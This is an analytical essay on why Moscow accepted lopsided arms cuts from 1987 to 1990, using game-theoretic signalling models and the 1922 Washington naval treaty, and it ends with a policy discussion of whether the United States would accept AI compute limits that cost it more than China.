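Brooks and Wohlforth say that other views the two officers described in the same interview amounted to retrenchment. The officers had favoured smaller armed forces, fewer troops in eastern Europe and an end to building aircraft carriers. Gareev had also wanted a crash programme in military microelectronics, on the scale of the nuclear effort of the 1950s, but Brooks and Wohlforth doubt that the country could have afforded it.

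Brooks and Wohlforth are probably right that Gareev was proposing a form of retrenchment. But his programme did not require an arms treaty or require Moscow to give up more than its rival. The Soviet Union could have followed most of it, saved a good deal of money and kept its SS-20s. The programme is therefore weak evidence against their general theory, but it shows that a Soviet leader worried about costs had options other than accepting larger cuts.

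### How much the cuts saved

Brooks and Wohlforth do not estimate what either treaty saved, but it is possible to make a rough comparison.

The INF Treaty can't have saved Moscow much money. It had already paid for the missiles, so it could save only on crews, maintenance and eventual replacements. It also had to pay to destroy the missiles and host American inspectors. The Votkinsk plant stayed open to make intercontinental missiles, so Moscow didn't save the expense of running it.

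The unilateral cuts of December 1988 were worth far more. Gorbachev had told the Politburo that the army had six million people, so the announced reduction of 500,000 was about a twelfth of the total. If military spending, then 15 to 20 percent of GDP, had fallen in proportion, Moscow would have saved about 1.3 to 1.7 percent of GDP. The true figure was probably lower, because conscripts cost little compared with weapons and the discharged officers needed housing.

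A year later Moscow announced an 8 percent cut in military spending, according to the Los Angeles Times. If it applied to all military spending, the cut would equal 1.2 to 1.6 percent of GDP, or between a ninth and a seventh of the 1989 budget deficit. That was substantial, but not enough to balance the budget.

The CFE Treaty, by contrast, added costs at first because Moscow had to pay to destroy the equipment. It could save money in the long run if Moscow built fewer new tanks, but Moscow was still building thousands a year in 1990, according to a hostile account from the Heritage Foundation.

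Moscow saved most from the cuts it made without a treaty. By the official totals, the CFE Treaty was more lopsided than the INF Treaty (2.7 to 1 against 2.2 to 1), but neither saved much money at first. This is a problem for the economic explanation, because Moscow did not need to accept larger cuts than its rival to save money.

Cost could still have mattered indirectly. On 4 October 1986, a week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that Moscow would lose another round of the arms race "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". That was a good economic reason to propose the Reykjavik package, which would have limited SDI, but a weaker reason to separate INF from it four months later, which gave up his leverage over SDI.

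A treaty could also help economic reform even if it saved no money. Snyder (1988) traced Soviet expansionism largely to the Communist Party and the command economy. These institutions, he argued, had developed in response to an exaggerated foreign threat and now held back development. If he was right, an agreement that made the West look less dangerous would have weakened the opponents of reform.

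### Whether conservatives agreed

Brooks and Wohlforth find that many officials with old ideas reacted to Soviet decline in the same way as those with new ones, which is evidence against the view that the meaning of decline depended on new ideas. Yazov, who joined the coup attempt against Gorbachev in 1991, said in 1999 that the country had lacked the power to oppose NATO and had to keep reducing its weapons, especially the expensive ones. Akhromeyev and Kornienko wrote that the economy could no longer support a military confrontation.

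Igor Belousov, who ran the commission overseeing the defence industry, went further in a discussion of strategic arms. He said the economy was nearly broken and that Moscow could accept "a 2:1 disadvantage", or worse. This is their clearest evidence that economic strain made officials willing to accept unequal terms. But Belousov took up his post in 1988 or later, so the remark probably came after the INF Treaty.

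Conservatives supported parts of the INF Treaty. According to Politburo records from October 1986, Ligachev and Ryzhkov argued for greater concessions on intermediate-range missiles, and nobody at the February 1987 session opposed negotiating those missiles separately from the rest of the arms control package. But Sokolov and Akhromeyev objected to giving up the SS-23, and in 1990 the General Staff moved tens of thousands of weapons out of the area the CFE Treaty would cover.

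Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge the dispute over the SS-23. They argue that conservatives no longer opposed all concessions by Moscow, only particular ones. In their view, both sides accepted retrenchment and disagreed only about its terms. This is a fair defence of their theory, but those terms are what made the treaties lopsided.

English distrusts Yazov's testimony in any case, because Yazov owed his job to Gorbachev and had reason to go along with him. English cites a biography of Yazov that describes officers' anger at the cuts of December 1988. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the same book shows Yazov defending the cuts to his officers, mainly on economic grounds. According to the book, Yazov also commissioned a study of earlier Russian military reforms and was most impressed by the troop cuts after the Crimean War.

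Yazov probably believed the army cost too much. His memory of the politics is less reliable. He claimed there had been "no conflict whatsoever" between the political leadership and the military, although the leadership had to press officers for six months before they accepted the loss of the SS-23.

### Why the change came after 1985

In *Ideology and the Cold War*, the 1999 article to which Wohlforth was replying, Kramer doubted that the archives would ever fully vindicate either side. His sharpest criticism, as Trachtenberg (2014) recounts in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, concerned timing. Politburo transcripts from as early as 1980 are full of worry about the country's relative power, yet Kramer thought that none of Gorbachev's three predecessors would have considered the liberalising steps Gorbachev took.

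Wohlforth answered that leaders first try remedies that leave the basic policy unchanged, and that only years of bad results show that a slump is not temporary. Gorbachev also began with such a remedy, a programme to speed up growth, and turned to more radical measures when it failed.

Trachtenberg thinks Wohlforth should have taken his argument further. He says Soviet leaders had known about the economic problem since the late 1960s, and suggests that it may have moderated their policy long before Gorbachev. His main evidence is Poland, where the opposition movement Solidarity was challenging communist rule. On 10 December 1981 Andropov told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would not send troops even if Solidarity took control. He cited the economic sanctions the West might impose, and no one disagreed.

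Three weeks earlier, the same leaders had turned down the zero option. The two decisions are consistent if Soviet leaders avoided expensive policies but kept cheap ones. Invading Poland would have been very costly, whereas keeping missiles they had already built was cheap. Economic strain could therefore have been strong in 1981 without affecting the missile talks. For the same reason, it is a weak explanation for why the Soviet Union gave up those missiles in 1987.

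The Soviet budget under Gorbachev, using figures that Brooks and Wohlforth collected, also fits the later decisions better:

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget deficit, percent of GDP | 2.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11 | 14 |
| Internal debt, percent of GDP | 20 | 22 | 36 | 43 | 55 |
| Arms control decision | Zero in Europe, as part of a package | INF Treaty | Unilateral cuts | Equal ceilings accepted | CFE Treaty |

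When Gorbachev agreed in February 1987 to negotiate INF separately from strategic and space weapons, the Soviet economy had just grown by 4.1 percent, its best result of his time in office, thanks to a good harvest. He was still increasing military spending. Brooks and Wohlforth write that the failure of his first economic programme became apparent by 1988, and that his foreign policy proposals became truly radical only then. By their dating, the main INF concessions came before both.

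### What each explanation accounts for

Economic strain explains why Gorbachev wanted calmer relations with the West in 1987 and why few civilians in the leadership resisted. It does not explain why he gave up so many missiles when doing so saved so little money. New thinking explains this better, because a leader who no longer expected an American attack had less use for a lead in missiles. But the General Staff, not the new thinkers, had drafted the abolition plan that the INF treaty grew out of.

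Neither explanation covers the Soviet fear of the Pershing II, which was a military reason to want a deal. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues more broadly that the leading accounts of the period leave the larger questions unanswered unless they treat nuclear weapons as central.

Explaining the unilateral cuts of 1988 requires both economic strain and new thinking. The coming five-year plan explains why Gorbachev acted that year, and Ryzhkov's support shows that the economic argument persuaded people who were not new thinkers. New thinking explains why Gorbachev chose to withdraw the units best suited to an attack.

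Cost does less to explain why Moscow accepted equal ceilings in 1989. By the Pact's own count, it had to cut its tanks by 66 percent to reach 20,000. If both sides had cut by 66 percent, the Pact would have saved just as much and kept its lead of almost two to one. NATO would have refused, as it had in Vienna, so economic strain may have contributed by making Moscow keener to reach an agreement. But a leadership that still valued the lead could have saved money through unilateral cuts without agreeing to equal ceilings. New thinking gave Soviet leaders a reason to see the lead itself as a problem.

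By the time Moscow signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990, the collapse of the Warsaw Pact had left it with few good alternatives, which is enough to explain the signature without economic strain or new thinking. The transfers beyond the Urals also count against simple versions of both explanations, because the General Staff kept weapons that the country could hardly afford and did not need under the new doctrine.

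Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, writes that far-reaching change requires both personal will and favourable circumstances. The balance between the two shifted across these decisions. Gorbachev had the most room to choose in 1987, when economic pressure was weakest, and much less by 1990.

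## What the accepted cuts had in common

Soviet leaders refused two sets of unequal cuts before 1985, then made or accepted four between 1987 and 1990. For the refused cuts, the table shows what Moscow would have given up and received.

| Decision | What Moscow gave up | What it received | Who objected | What remained as a safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vienna troop talks, refused from 1973 | 225,000 troops, by the first Western count | Withdrawal of 77,000 NATO troops, with no separate limit on West Germany's | No known dissent in Moscow | Strategic missiles |
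| Zero option, refused 1981–1983 | Missiles with 1,279 warheads | Cancellation of 572 missiles not yet in Europe | No known dissent, though Kvitsinsky explored a compromise | Strategic missiles |
| SS-20s and other intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | 889 missiles | Destruction of 677 American missiles, including every Pershing II | Officers, privately at first | Strategic missiles, interim ceilings, inspections |
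| SS-23s, 1987 | 239 missiles | A ban on new American missiles of the same class | Sokolov and Akhromeyev | Strategic missiles, shorter-range weapons, the lead in tanks |
| Unilateral cuts, 1988 | 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks | Nothing in exchange | Officers, while Yazov tried to soften the details | Strategic missiles, most of the lead in tanks |
| CFE ceilings, 1989–1990 | 19,689 Soviet items, raised to 37,174 in 1991 | Cuts of 3,733 NATO items, excluding East German ones, and ceilings on NATO's forces | The General Staff, mainly through evasion | Strategic missiles, equipment beyond the Urals, inspections |

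What Moscow got in return doesn't explain which cuts it accepted. It got nothing for the cuts of December 1988, but in 1982 it turned down an outline that would have cancelled every Pershing II. The size of a cut doesn't explain the objections either, since the SS-23s were the smallest item in the table and caused the worst quarrel.

### What the weapons were worth

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, but only the United States gave up missiles that could strike the other superpower's main territory. Of the American missiles, 677 were Pershing IIs and cruise missiles built to hit Soviet territory from western Europe. None of the Soviet missiles could reach the 48 contiguous American states.

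That count overstates how well the Soviet Union did in the exchange, because it leaves out the western Europeans who lived within range of the SS-20. But it is close to how Soviet leaders saw the exchange, since the Pershing II's short flight time made it the weapon they most wanted removed.

The Soviets also kept a much larger nuclear force than they gave up. In 1990 the Soviet Union declared more than 10,000 warheads on its strategic missiles and bombers, about eight times as many as its intermediate-range missiles had carried. Some of the strategic missiles could have hit the same European targets.

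Soviet planners had worked for two decades to make that force harder to destroy. For *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed Vitalii Tsygichko, a former General Staff analyst who took part in tests of missile silos between 1964 and 1966. The testers set off charges between 20 metres and more than a kilometre from working missiles. They found that a nuclear explosion on the ground would probably disable any missile within a kilometre, and that one warhead could disable two silos less than two kilometres apart. The military responded by spacing out its silos and starting work on mobile intercontinental missiles, a class that later included the SS-25.

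Tsygichko also said that the Politburo had accepted deterrence in 1965, although Soviet propaganda still called it immoral. If so, Soviet leaders already believed that neither side would start a war while both could retaliate. This made it safer to give up the SS-20s, but it doesn't explain why Moscow did so in 1987, because Soviet leaders would have held the same belief when they refused in 1981.

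### The General Staff's studies of nuclear war

The Soviet lead in tanks was also less useful than it appeared. One Pact plan called for Czechoslovak forces to reach Dijon, in eastern France, in nine days, but the General Staff's studies had found that a nuclear battlefield would stop such an advance.

From 1967 to 1977 Tsygichko headed the department that modelled land warfare at a research institute serving the defence ministry. He told Hines and colleagues that in the early 1970s his models predicted that if both sides used 15 to 20 percent of their nuclear weapons on one front (a group of several armies), the destruction would end the fighting there. The modellers then looked for a level of nuclear use that would still let a Soviet front keep attacking, working down from 20 percent of the two arsenals to 2 percent. Even at 2 percent, all movement in the models stopped for two days while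 the surviving commanders worked out what they had left, and it was doubtful that the offensive could resume after that.

The institute also modelled the Pact's basic plan to strike every NATO airfield. Winds in Europe blow mostly eastward, so the worst contamination in the model fell on the Pact's own troops and the supply areas behind them in eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. Soviet officers had only recently begun to consider such effects. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, they paid no attention to the environmental effects of nuclear war before the 1970s.

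The General Staff's operations directorate spent six months checking the model and confirmed the results. In 1973 Tsygichko briefed Viktor Kulikov, then chief of the General Staff, who told him to change his conclusions or retire. Tsygichko refused and kept his post, but his superiors classified the findings so highly that few officers saw them. Field commanders continued to train with maps that showed contamination as neat patches their troops could drive around. In 1988 Kulikov, by then the Pact's commander, was still asking for more stockpiles and airstrips.

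Tsygichko was sure that Kulikov believed the results but could not accept their implications. The conclusion that a war could not be won contradicted Marxist-Leninist doctrine. It would also have justified deep cuts in military spending, and thousands of officers would have lost their posts.

This account comes largely from one man, Tsygichko, and survives in an interviewer's notes from 1990 and 1991. He had left the army because he thought it was suppressing his best work. Gareev disputed the findings at the time, with calculations in which the troops lost fewer men and could continue after each nuclear strike. The dates are also uncertain, since Savranskaya and Blanton put the key studies in 1968 and 1972. But others shared Tsygichko's view of the plans. At a meeting of former planners in 2006, a retired Polish staff officer called them "science fiction", and a Soviet general who had served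 in the operations directorate agreed.

The studies could support two opposite policies. One was to abolish nuclear weapons so that the Soviet lead in tanks would matter again, which is how Starodubov explained Akhromeyev's plan of 1986. The other was to give up some of the tanks, because a lead the army could not use was worth little. After the INF Treaty, NATO still had several thousand shorter-range nuclear weapons in western Europe, so a Soviet tank offensive in 1988 would have faced much the same problem as in 1973.

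Some officers had already considered smaller forces. Tsygichko recalled a study that circulated among senior commanders in the summer of 1984 with the authorisation of Ogarkov, who lost his post that September. The study recommended cutting the armed forces by up to half and replacing conscripts with professionals.

So the Soviet Union lost less by giving up its lead in tanks than one would expect from the numbers. But commanders had known this, or could have known it, for about 15 years before Gorbachev acted on it. Tanks also helped Moscow control eastern Europe, which nuclear weapons could not do.

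### Kydd's model of reassurance

Besides changing the weapons on either side, a concession can persuade a rival that the state making it has no plans to attack. The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out how this might work in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and applied it to Gorbachev. In this account, a concession is persuasive if a state with peaceful aims would gain by making it and a state with aggressive aims would lose. Such a concession is a costly signal, unlike a promise or a speech, which either kind of state can make.

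In the model, two states each choose whether to cooperate, for instance by limiting their arms, or to compete. Each knows its own aims but not the other's. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give these payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoff to a peaceful state | Payoff to an aggressive state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It competes while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
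| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other competes | −1 | −1 |

A peaceful state most prefers that both sides cooperate, while an aggressive state most prefers to exploit a rival that has lowered its defenses. Either kind loses the same amount if the other side exploits it.

Kydd defines trust, *t*, as the probability each state assigns to the other being peaceful. If the states meet only once, a peaceful state can expect 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from competing, so it will cooperate only if *t* is at least one half. If *t* is one third, cooperating is worth 0 and competing is worth 0.33, so two peaceful states will arm against each other.

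Kydd's solution is to add an earlier round about something else. Its payoffs are those in the table multiplied by a number *s*, which measures how much is at stake in that round. Suppose that peaceful states cooperate in this round and aggressive ones do not. Each side then learns whether the other is peaceful or aggressive, and a peaceful state cooperates in the second round only if its partner cooperated in the first. This works only if neither kind of state would do better by behaving like the other kind.

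A peaceful state that cooperates in the first round can expect *t*(2*s* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*s* over both rounds. If it competes instead, it can expect *ts*, because a peaceful partner will then distrust it. If *t* is below one half, it is therefore willing to cooperate as long as *s* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

An aggressive state that pretends to be peaceful can expect a payoff of *t*(*s* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*s*. The 2 is what it gains by exploiting its trusting partner in the second round. If it competes from the start, it can expect 2*ts*, so it stops pretending once *s* is at least 2*t*.

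The first step therefore separates the two kinds of state when *s* lies between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). If trust is one third, this range runs from 0.67 to 2. The next table gives the expected payoffs for a first step below the range, inside it and above it:

| Stakes of the first step | Peaceful state cooperates | Peaceful state competes | Aggressive state cooperates | Aggressive state competes |
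| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

At 0.5, both kinds of state cooperate, so the other side learns nothing from cooperation. At 3, neither cooperates, because the peaceful state has too much to lose. At 1, only the peaceful state cooperates.

Kydd concludes that two peaceful states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other at the start. He is right mathematically, because the upper limit on the stakes, 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), is always larger than the lower limit, 2*t*. But the range between them becomes very narrow when trust is low. If *t* is 0.1, the stakes must lie between 0.20 and 0.25, and no government could measure the risks of a treaty that precisely.

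Both states in this game take the first step together and risk the same amount, but the cuts of December 1988 were one-sided. A similar comparison works for a one-sided cut. Suppose that Western trust is worth 12 to Moscow whatever its aims, and that for every 1,000 tanks it gives up, Moscow loses 1 if it is peaceful and 3 if it plans to attack. An aggressive Moscow would cut no more than 4,000 tanks, while a peaceful one would cut up to 12,000, so a cut between these figures would persuade the West that Moscow was peaceful.

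The choice of weapons can widen that range. If the same cut also removes river-crossing units, the loss to a peaceful state might still be about 1 for every 1,000 tanks, but the loss to an aggressive one might be 6. A cut of just over 2,000 tanks would then be enough. This gave Gorbachev a good reason to name those units in his speech to the United Nations.

### How people play the game

Yoder and Haynes tested the two-round game on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned each player to be peaceful or aggressive, varied the stakes and the level of trust, and paid the players according to the results.

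The players behaved roughly as Kydd expected. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated in the second round most often when the first round had intermediate stakes. Cooperation was also stronger evidence that a player was peaceful when it was riskier. Peaceful players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes (0.2) and nearly 85 percent at the highest (2).

But the students cooperated far less often than the model predicts. When trust was one third, two peaceful players failed to reach cooperation 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The model assumes that states take a risk whenever they would gain on average, but many people seem to want a larger margin. Students playing for small sums are a poor substitute for governments, but governments have more to lose and may well be more cautious.

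### How Western governments reacted

Kydd compared the model with what American politicians, commentators and newspaper editorial writers wrote about Moscow. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh 2007) reports that Kydd found the Soviet proposals of 1985 to stop nuclear tests and missile deployments had little effect on American opinion. The concessions that changed it were Moscow's acceptance of the zero option, withdrawal from Afghanistan, unilateral cuts and acceptance of the anti-communist revolutions in eastern Europe.

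This fits the model well. An aggressive state could also have offered to stop testing, because it could start again whenever it liked, as the Soviet Union did in February 1987. Such a state would have lost much more by destroying its SS-20s or letting go of its allies.

The change was gradual. In May 1988, five months after signing the INF Treaty, Reagan was asked in Moscow about calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire". He replied that he had been talking about another time. Thatcher had told Gorbachev in 1987 that western Europeans felt threatened by his army. In November 1988, before Gorbachev announced his unilateral cuts, she said that the West was no longer in a Cold War.

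The new American administration was harder to convince. In January 1989, after the United Nations speech, Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said Gorbachev seemed to want to use a peace offensive to make trouble within the Western alliance. Bush spent his first months in office reviewing policy towards Moscow.

The West German government acted on its new opinion in the spring of 1989, when it pressed its allies to put off a decision on the successor to the Lance missile. NATO agreed to wait until 1992. Bush cancelled the new missile in May 1990, and two months later NATO's leaders declared that nuclear weapons would be weapons of last resort. Moscow had failed to get limits on the new missile in the INF talks, but it got the cancellation without a treaty.

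The concessions came too close together to tell how much each one contributed. Gorbachev had also released political prisoners and made emigration easier, which improved his reputation in the West without risk to Soviet defences. Popular pressure in West Germany would have made new missiles difficult to deploy in any case.

Convincing another government of one's good intentions also did not guarantee a large reward. Walsh points out that the United States was willing to help reshape NATO to reassure Moscow but offered little economic aid. Democrats in Congress wanted to give more, but Bush preferred to give less and blocked them. Both sides may have believed that Gorbachev was sincere and still disagreed about what his sincerity was worth to the United States.

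### Weakness and good intentions

A state may make concessions because it is weak, whatever its aims. Offensive realists, who hold that states can never be sure of each other's intentions and must plan for the worst, raise this objection to costly signals. As Yoder and Haynes explain it, even an aggressive state will cooperate when it has little chance of exploiting anyone, then wait for a better opportunity.

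Kydd's game can be adapted to this case by assuming that weakness reduces what an aggressive state could gain from exploiting its rival in the first round, and that the state expects to have recovered by the second. Trust stays at one third, and all the other payoffs stay the same.

| Aggressive state's gain from exploiting its rival now | Smallest first step that it would refuse | Largest first step that a peaceful state would take |
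| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |

As the aggressive state gets weaker, it becomes willing to make larger concessions to buy time. In the last row the range has disappeared, so a peaceful state cannot prove its intentions with any concession it would risk.

By this reasoning, the later concessions should have persuaded the West less than the earlier ones. In early 1988 the Pact still had the stronger ground forces in central Europe, so the cuts announced that December gave up a usable advantage, at least in a war that stayed non-nuclear. In the autumn of 1989, Moscow still had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in eastern Europe and did not use them to save its allies' governments. By November 1990 it had lost those allies and agreed to bring the troops home, so signing the CFE Treaty that month revealed little about what it would have done from a stronger position.

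Destroying weapons reassures an adversary more than withdrawing them, because a state that plans to attack later will want them back. Soviet crews blew up the SS-23s and most of the SS-20s while American inspectors watched. The tanks the army moved beyond the Urals were less reassuring, since trains could bring them back.

A second danger for the state that concedes is that its rival may decide it is weak and keep asking for more, which was Gorbachev's complaint to Shultz in April 1987. Kydd's model leaves this danger out because it assumes each side is uncertain only about the other's aims, not the other's strength.

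### Conditions for acceptance

Six conditions seem to have helped Moscow to accept unequal cuts. Only the first three applied in all four cases.

| Condition | SS-20s | SS-23s | Unilateral cuts | CFE ceilings | Present in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The state could still deter an attack by other means | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| The leader cared more about better relations than about the lead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
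| The leader could win over, bypass or overrule opponents at home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | All |
| The rival gave up a weapon that the state feared | Yes | Partly | No | No | Some |
| Inspectors could check that both sides complied | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| The state urgently needed to save money | No | No | Yes | Yes | Some |

The SS-23 is marked "partly" in the fourth row because the United States gave up only the right to build such a missile. The "mostly" in the third row reflects the General Staff's evasion, which Gorbachev did not prevent.

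The same leader made all these decisions within four years, so anything that stayed constant during that time will look like a common condition. The earlier refusals help show which conditions mattered. Strategic missiles also protected the Soviet Union in 1973 and 1981, so the ability to deter an attack made the later cuts possible but did not bring them about. The leader's priorities did change, as Brezhnev and Andropov had given no sign that they would trade a military lead for better relations.

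The third condition is harder to test against the refusals. Brezhnev and Andropov never tried to push an unequal cut past their generals, so we don't know whether they could have. But Gorbachev's methods suggest he thought he needed to push his cuts past them. He adopted the General Staff's own plan in 1986, kept Akhromeyev out of the room in April 1987, and withheld the numbers from the Politburo in November 1988.

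### The United States at Washington, 1921–1922

All four Soviet cuts came from a country that was falling behind its rival. The United States was not in that position when it opened a conference on naval arms in Washington on 12 November 1921. It had the world's largest economy, and the warships it was building would have given it the strongest battle fleet by the middle of the decade. The secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations in his opening speech by proposing to scrap most of those ships, along with 15 older ones. He listed the tonnage that each of the three main naval powers would give up, counting unfinished ships at their planned weight:

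| | Tonnage to scrap, as proposed | Final ceiling for battleships and battle cruisers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 845,740 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 583,375 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 448,928 | 315,000 |

The United States offered to scrap nearly 1.9 tons of ships for every ton Japan would scrap, and 1.4 tons for every ton Britain would. Ships still under construction made up 618,000 tons of its share, and it had already spent more than $330 million on them. The treaty of February 1922 kept to this plan, with some changes to the list of ships.

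All three conditions common to the Soviet cuts were present in the American case. Two oceans protected the United States, and it kept a fleet equal to Britain's and two thirds larger than Japan's. Hughes had reason to value an agreement more than a naval lead, because Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships and might never have let the navy finish them. He also bypassed his own experts, rejecting the ceiling of about a million tons that the navy's General Board had recommended and drawing up his plan in secret with a few officials.

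The other conditions were present only in part. The US government worried about the alliance between Britain and Japan, and the conference ended it. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. The US government wanted to cut spending and taxes after the war, but it could have afforded the fleet. So a state doesn't have to be in decline to accept the larger cut, although it helps if its lead is expensive and not yet complete. Japan, which had scrapped the least but had the lowest ceiling of the three, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

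## Would the United States accept AI limits that cost it more than China?

The United States has far more computing power for AI than China, so setting the same limit for both countries would mostly restrict the United States. Neither government had publicly proposed such a limit by early December 2026. The conditions that accompanied the Soviet cuts suggest that Washington has less reason to accept one than Moscow had. The main exception is that American AI systems may endanger the United States itself, whereas Soviet missiles posed no comparable danger to Moscow.

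### What the United States leads in

Companies train the most capable AI models, called "frontier" models, on large clusters of specialised chips. The American lead is clearest in these chips. The most advanced chip China can buy under an American licence is the H200, which Nvidia ranks below its best. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, and that China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending his government's export controls at the time, so his estimate is not neutral.

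Computing power is harder to compare, because neither government publishes a total. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI catalogued large AI clusters and found about 75 percent of their performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. But the catalogue covered only a fraction of the world's capacity and is now well over a year old. It also sorted machines by location, so China's share leaves out any computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict such rentals.

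The American lead in models is smaller than the lead in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that the United States was still ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. The technology investor Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, describes the Chinese AI industry as approaching parity. A country with a fifth of the computing power can stay this close by concentrating it on a few models and learning from methods that others publish.

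The gap between American and Chinese AI overlaps with the gap between closed models, which developers keep private and sell access to, and open models, which they publish for anyone to run. Most leading American models are closed and most leading Chinese ones are open, so the two gaps are easy to confuse. But American companies also publish open models, and Chinese companies don't have to publish their best ones. If China's strongest system stayed inside a company or a ministry, a comparison of publicly available models would overstate the American lead. And no agreement between the two governments could recall open models that people elsewhere have already downloaded.

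China leads in some military uses of AI. Charles Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, presumably including civilian ones, while the Pentagon plans to produce 300,000 military drones by 2027.

The Soviet Union led in tanks and missiles, but its economy was about half the size of the United States'. Today the United States leads China in computing power and also has the larger economy, at least at market exchange rates, so it has more to give up and is also, by most measures, the stronger party.

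### How an equal ceiling would fall

If we treat Epoch AI's shares as units, the United States starts with 75 and China with 15. The table shows how many each would have to give up under different ceilings.

| Ceiling for each country | United States gives up | China gives up | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 0 | 0, with room for 60 more | None |
| 15 | 60 | 0 | China cuts nothing |
| 10 | 65 | 5 | 13 to 1 |
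| 5 | 70 | 10 | 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 74 | 14 | 5.3 to 1 |

Even the most equal of these cuts has a ratio more than twice the INF Treaty's 2.2 to 1. As with missiles, a lower ceiling makes the cuts more equal, but both sides give up more.

The first row requires neither country to scrap anything, but the United States would still give up more than China because computing power, unlike the arsenals in the CFE talks, is growing quickly. Suppose both countries would otherwise double their computing power every year. China would go from 15 to 30 to 60 and reach the ceiling of 75 after about 2.3 years. Without the treaty, the United States would have had 375 by then, so it would have given up 300 units of growth and all of its lead, while China would have given up nothing. American export controls might slow China's growth, but they would only postpone this result.

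A freeze would instead preserve the United States' five-to-one lead over China, just as the East's proposal in Vienna for equal percentage cuts would have preserved the Warsaw Pact's lead in troops. NATO refused those cuts for that reason, and China could expect to lose from a freeze in the same way.

Whether the United States would accept a ceiling also depends on what the ceiling counts. A limit on each country's total chips would reduce what American companies can sell, because they use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. A limit on the size of a single training run would let them keep their chips and customers but would stop them from building larger models. American negotiators would probably prefer the second kind. In the CFE talks, a similar choice between counting all combat aircraft and counting only attack aircraft decided which alliance had to cut.

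### What people have proposed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably destroy humanity if anyone built it soon. In November 2025 it published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent this. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and restrict research into better training methods. They would also move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored sites.

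By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 20 times the computation that MIRI's limit would allow. For companies at the frontier, the limit is therefore close to a ban. That makes it easier to check, just as a ban on mobile missiles was easier to check than a ceiling. Inspectors who found one large undeclared cluster would have proof of a violation without counting every chip in the country.

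Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for much less in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published in September 2026. He proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. In a later essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. A speed limit would bind whichever company was moving fastest, probably an American one, but would not require it to give up its existing lead.

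In the Hoover Institution working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for a new détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. He argues that only financial and physical constraints limit the AI race, and that less competition between the governments would also ease the pressure on American companies to behave badly. The original détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s, produced agreements that mostly capped future growth. Washington might accept a cap more easily than a cut, but a cap at the American level would still let China catch up.

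Charles Ferguson considers such proposals unwise and unlikely to succeed. In one he mentions, Washington would give up its export controls in return for a safety treaty. He objects that the proposals would work only if every country complied, and that software and training data are easy to hide or falsify.

### What Washington has said

The US government has consistently defended its lead in AI. In March 2026 the White House used a legislative framework to ask Congress not to create a federal body to regulate AI and to stop state laws from obstructing "global AI dominance". In May President Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary reviews of new models. He explained, in remarks quoted by Niall Ferguson, that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted nothing to "get in the way of that." On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful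 models for review 30 days before release.

Trump repeated the point around his September summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. SI, short for "super intelligence", is his government's name for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said that "we have to watch it."

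### The dialogue with China

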